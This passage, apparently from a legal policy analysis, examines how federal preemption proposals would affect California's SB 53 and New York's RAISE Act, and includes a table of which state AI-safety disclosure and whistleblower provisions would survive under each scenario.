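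The industry objects that a federal floor would leave companies with different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, called for a harmonised national approach at a panel on 1 December, Keith reports. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. The case for uniformity is weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act than for most state AI laws, because New York copied most of California's text and one framework can satisfy both.

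### What would survive

Free-speech limits also apply to general deception law, so a company's political statements would be no easier to punish under the UCL. But the July bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so California's UCL and nuisance claims against OpenAI could continue. A private suit based on a violation of SB 53 would probably fail, because the bill would preempt the duty the suit relied on.

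| Outcome | What survives of the two state laws | General deception law |
|---|---|---|
| The executive order alone | Everything | Everything |
| Courts strike down the duty to publish views on risk | The misstatement clause, factual disclosures, incident reports and probably the adherence duty | Unaffected |
| Courts require proof of a knowing lie for political speech | Everything for system cards and marketing; a narrower ban for testimony and interviews | The same limit would probably apply |
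| Congress passes the July bill | California's whistleblower protections and arguably the adherence duty | Survives |
| Congress passes a federal floor | Whatever counts as more protective than the federal act | Probably survives |
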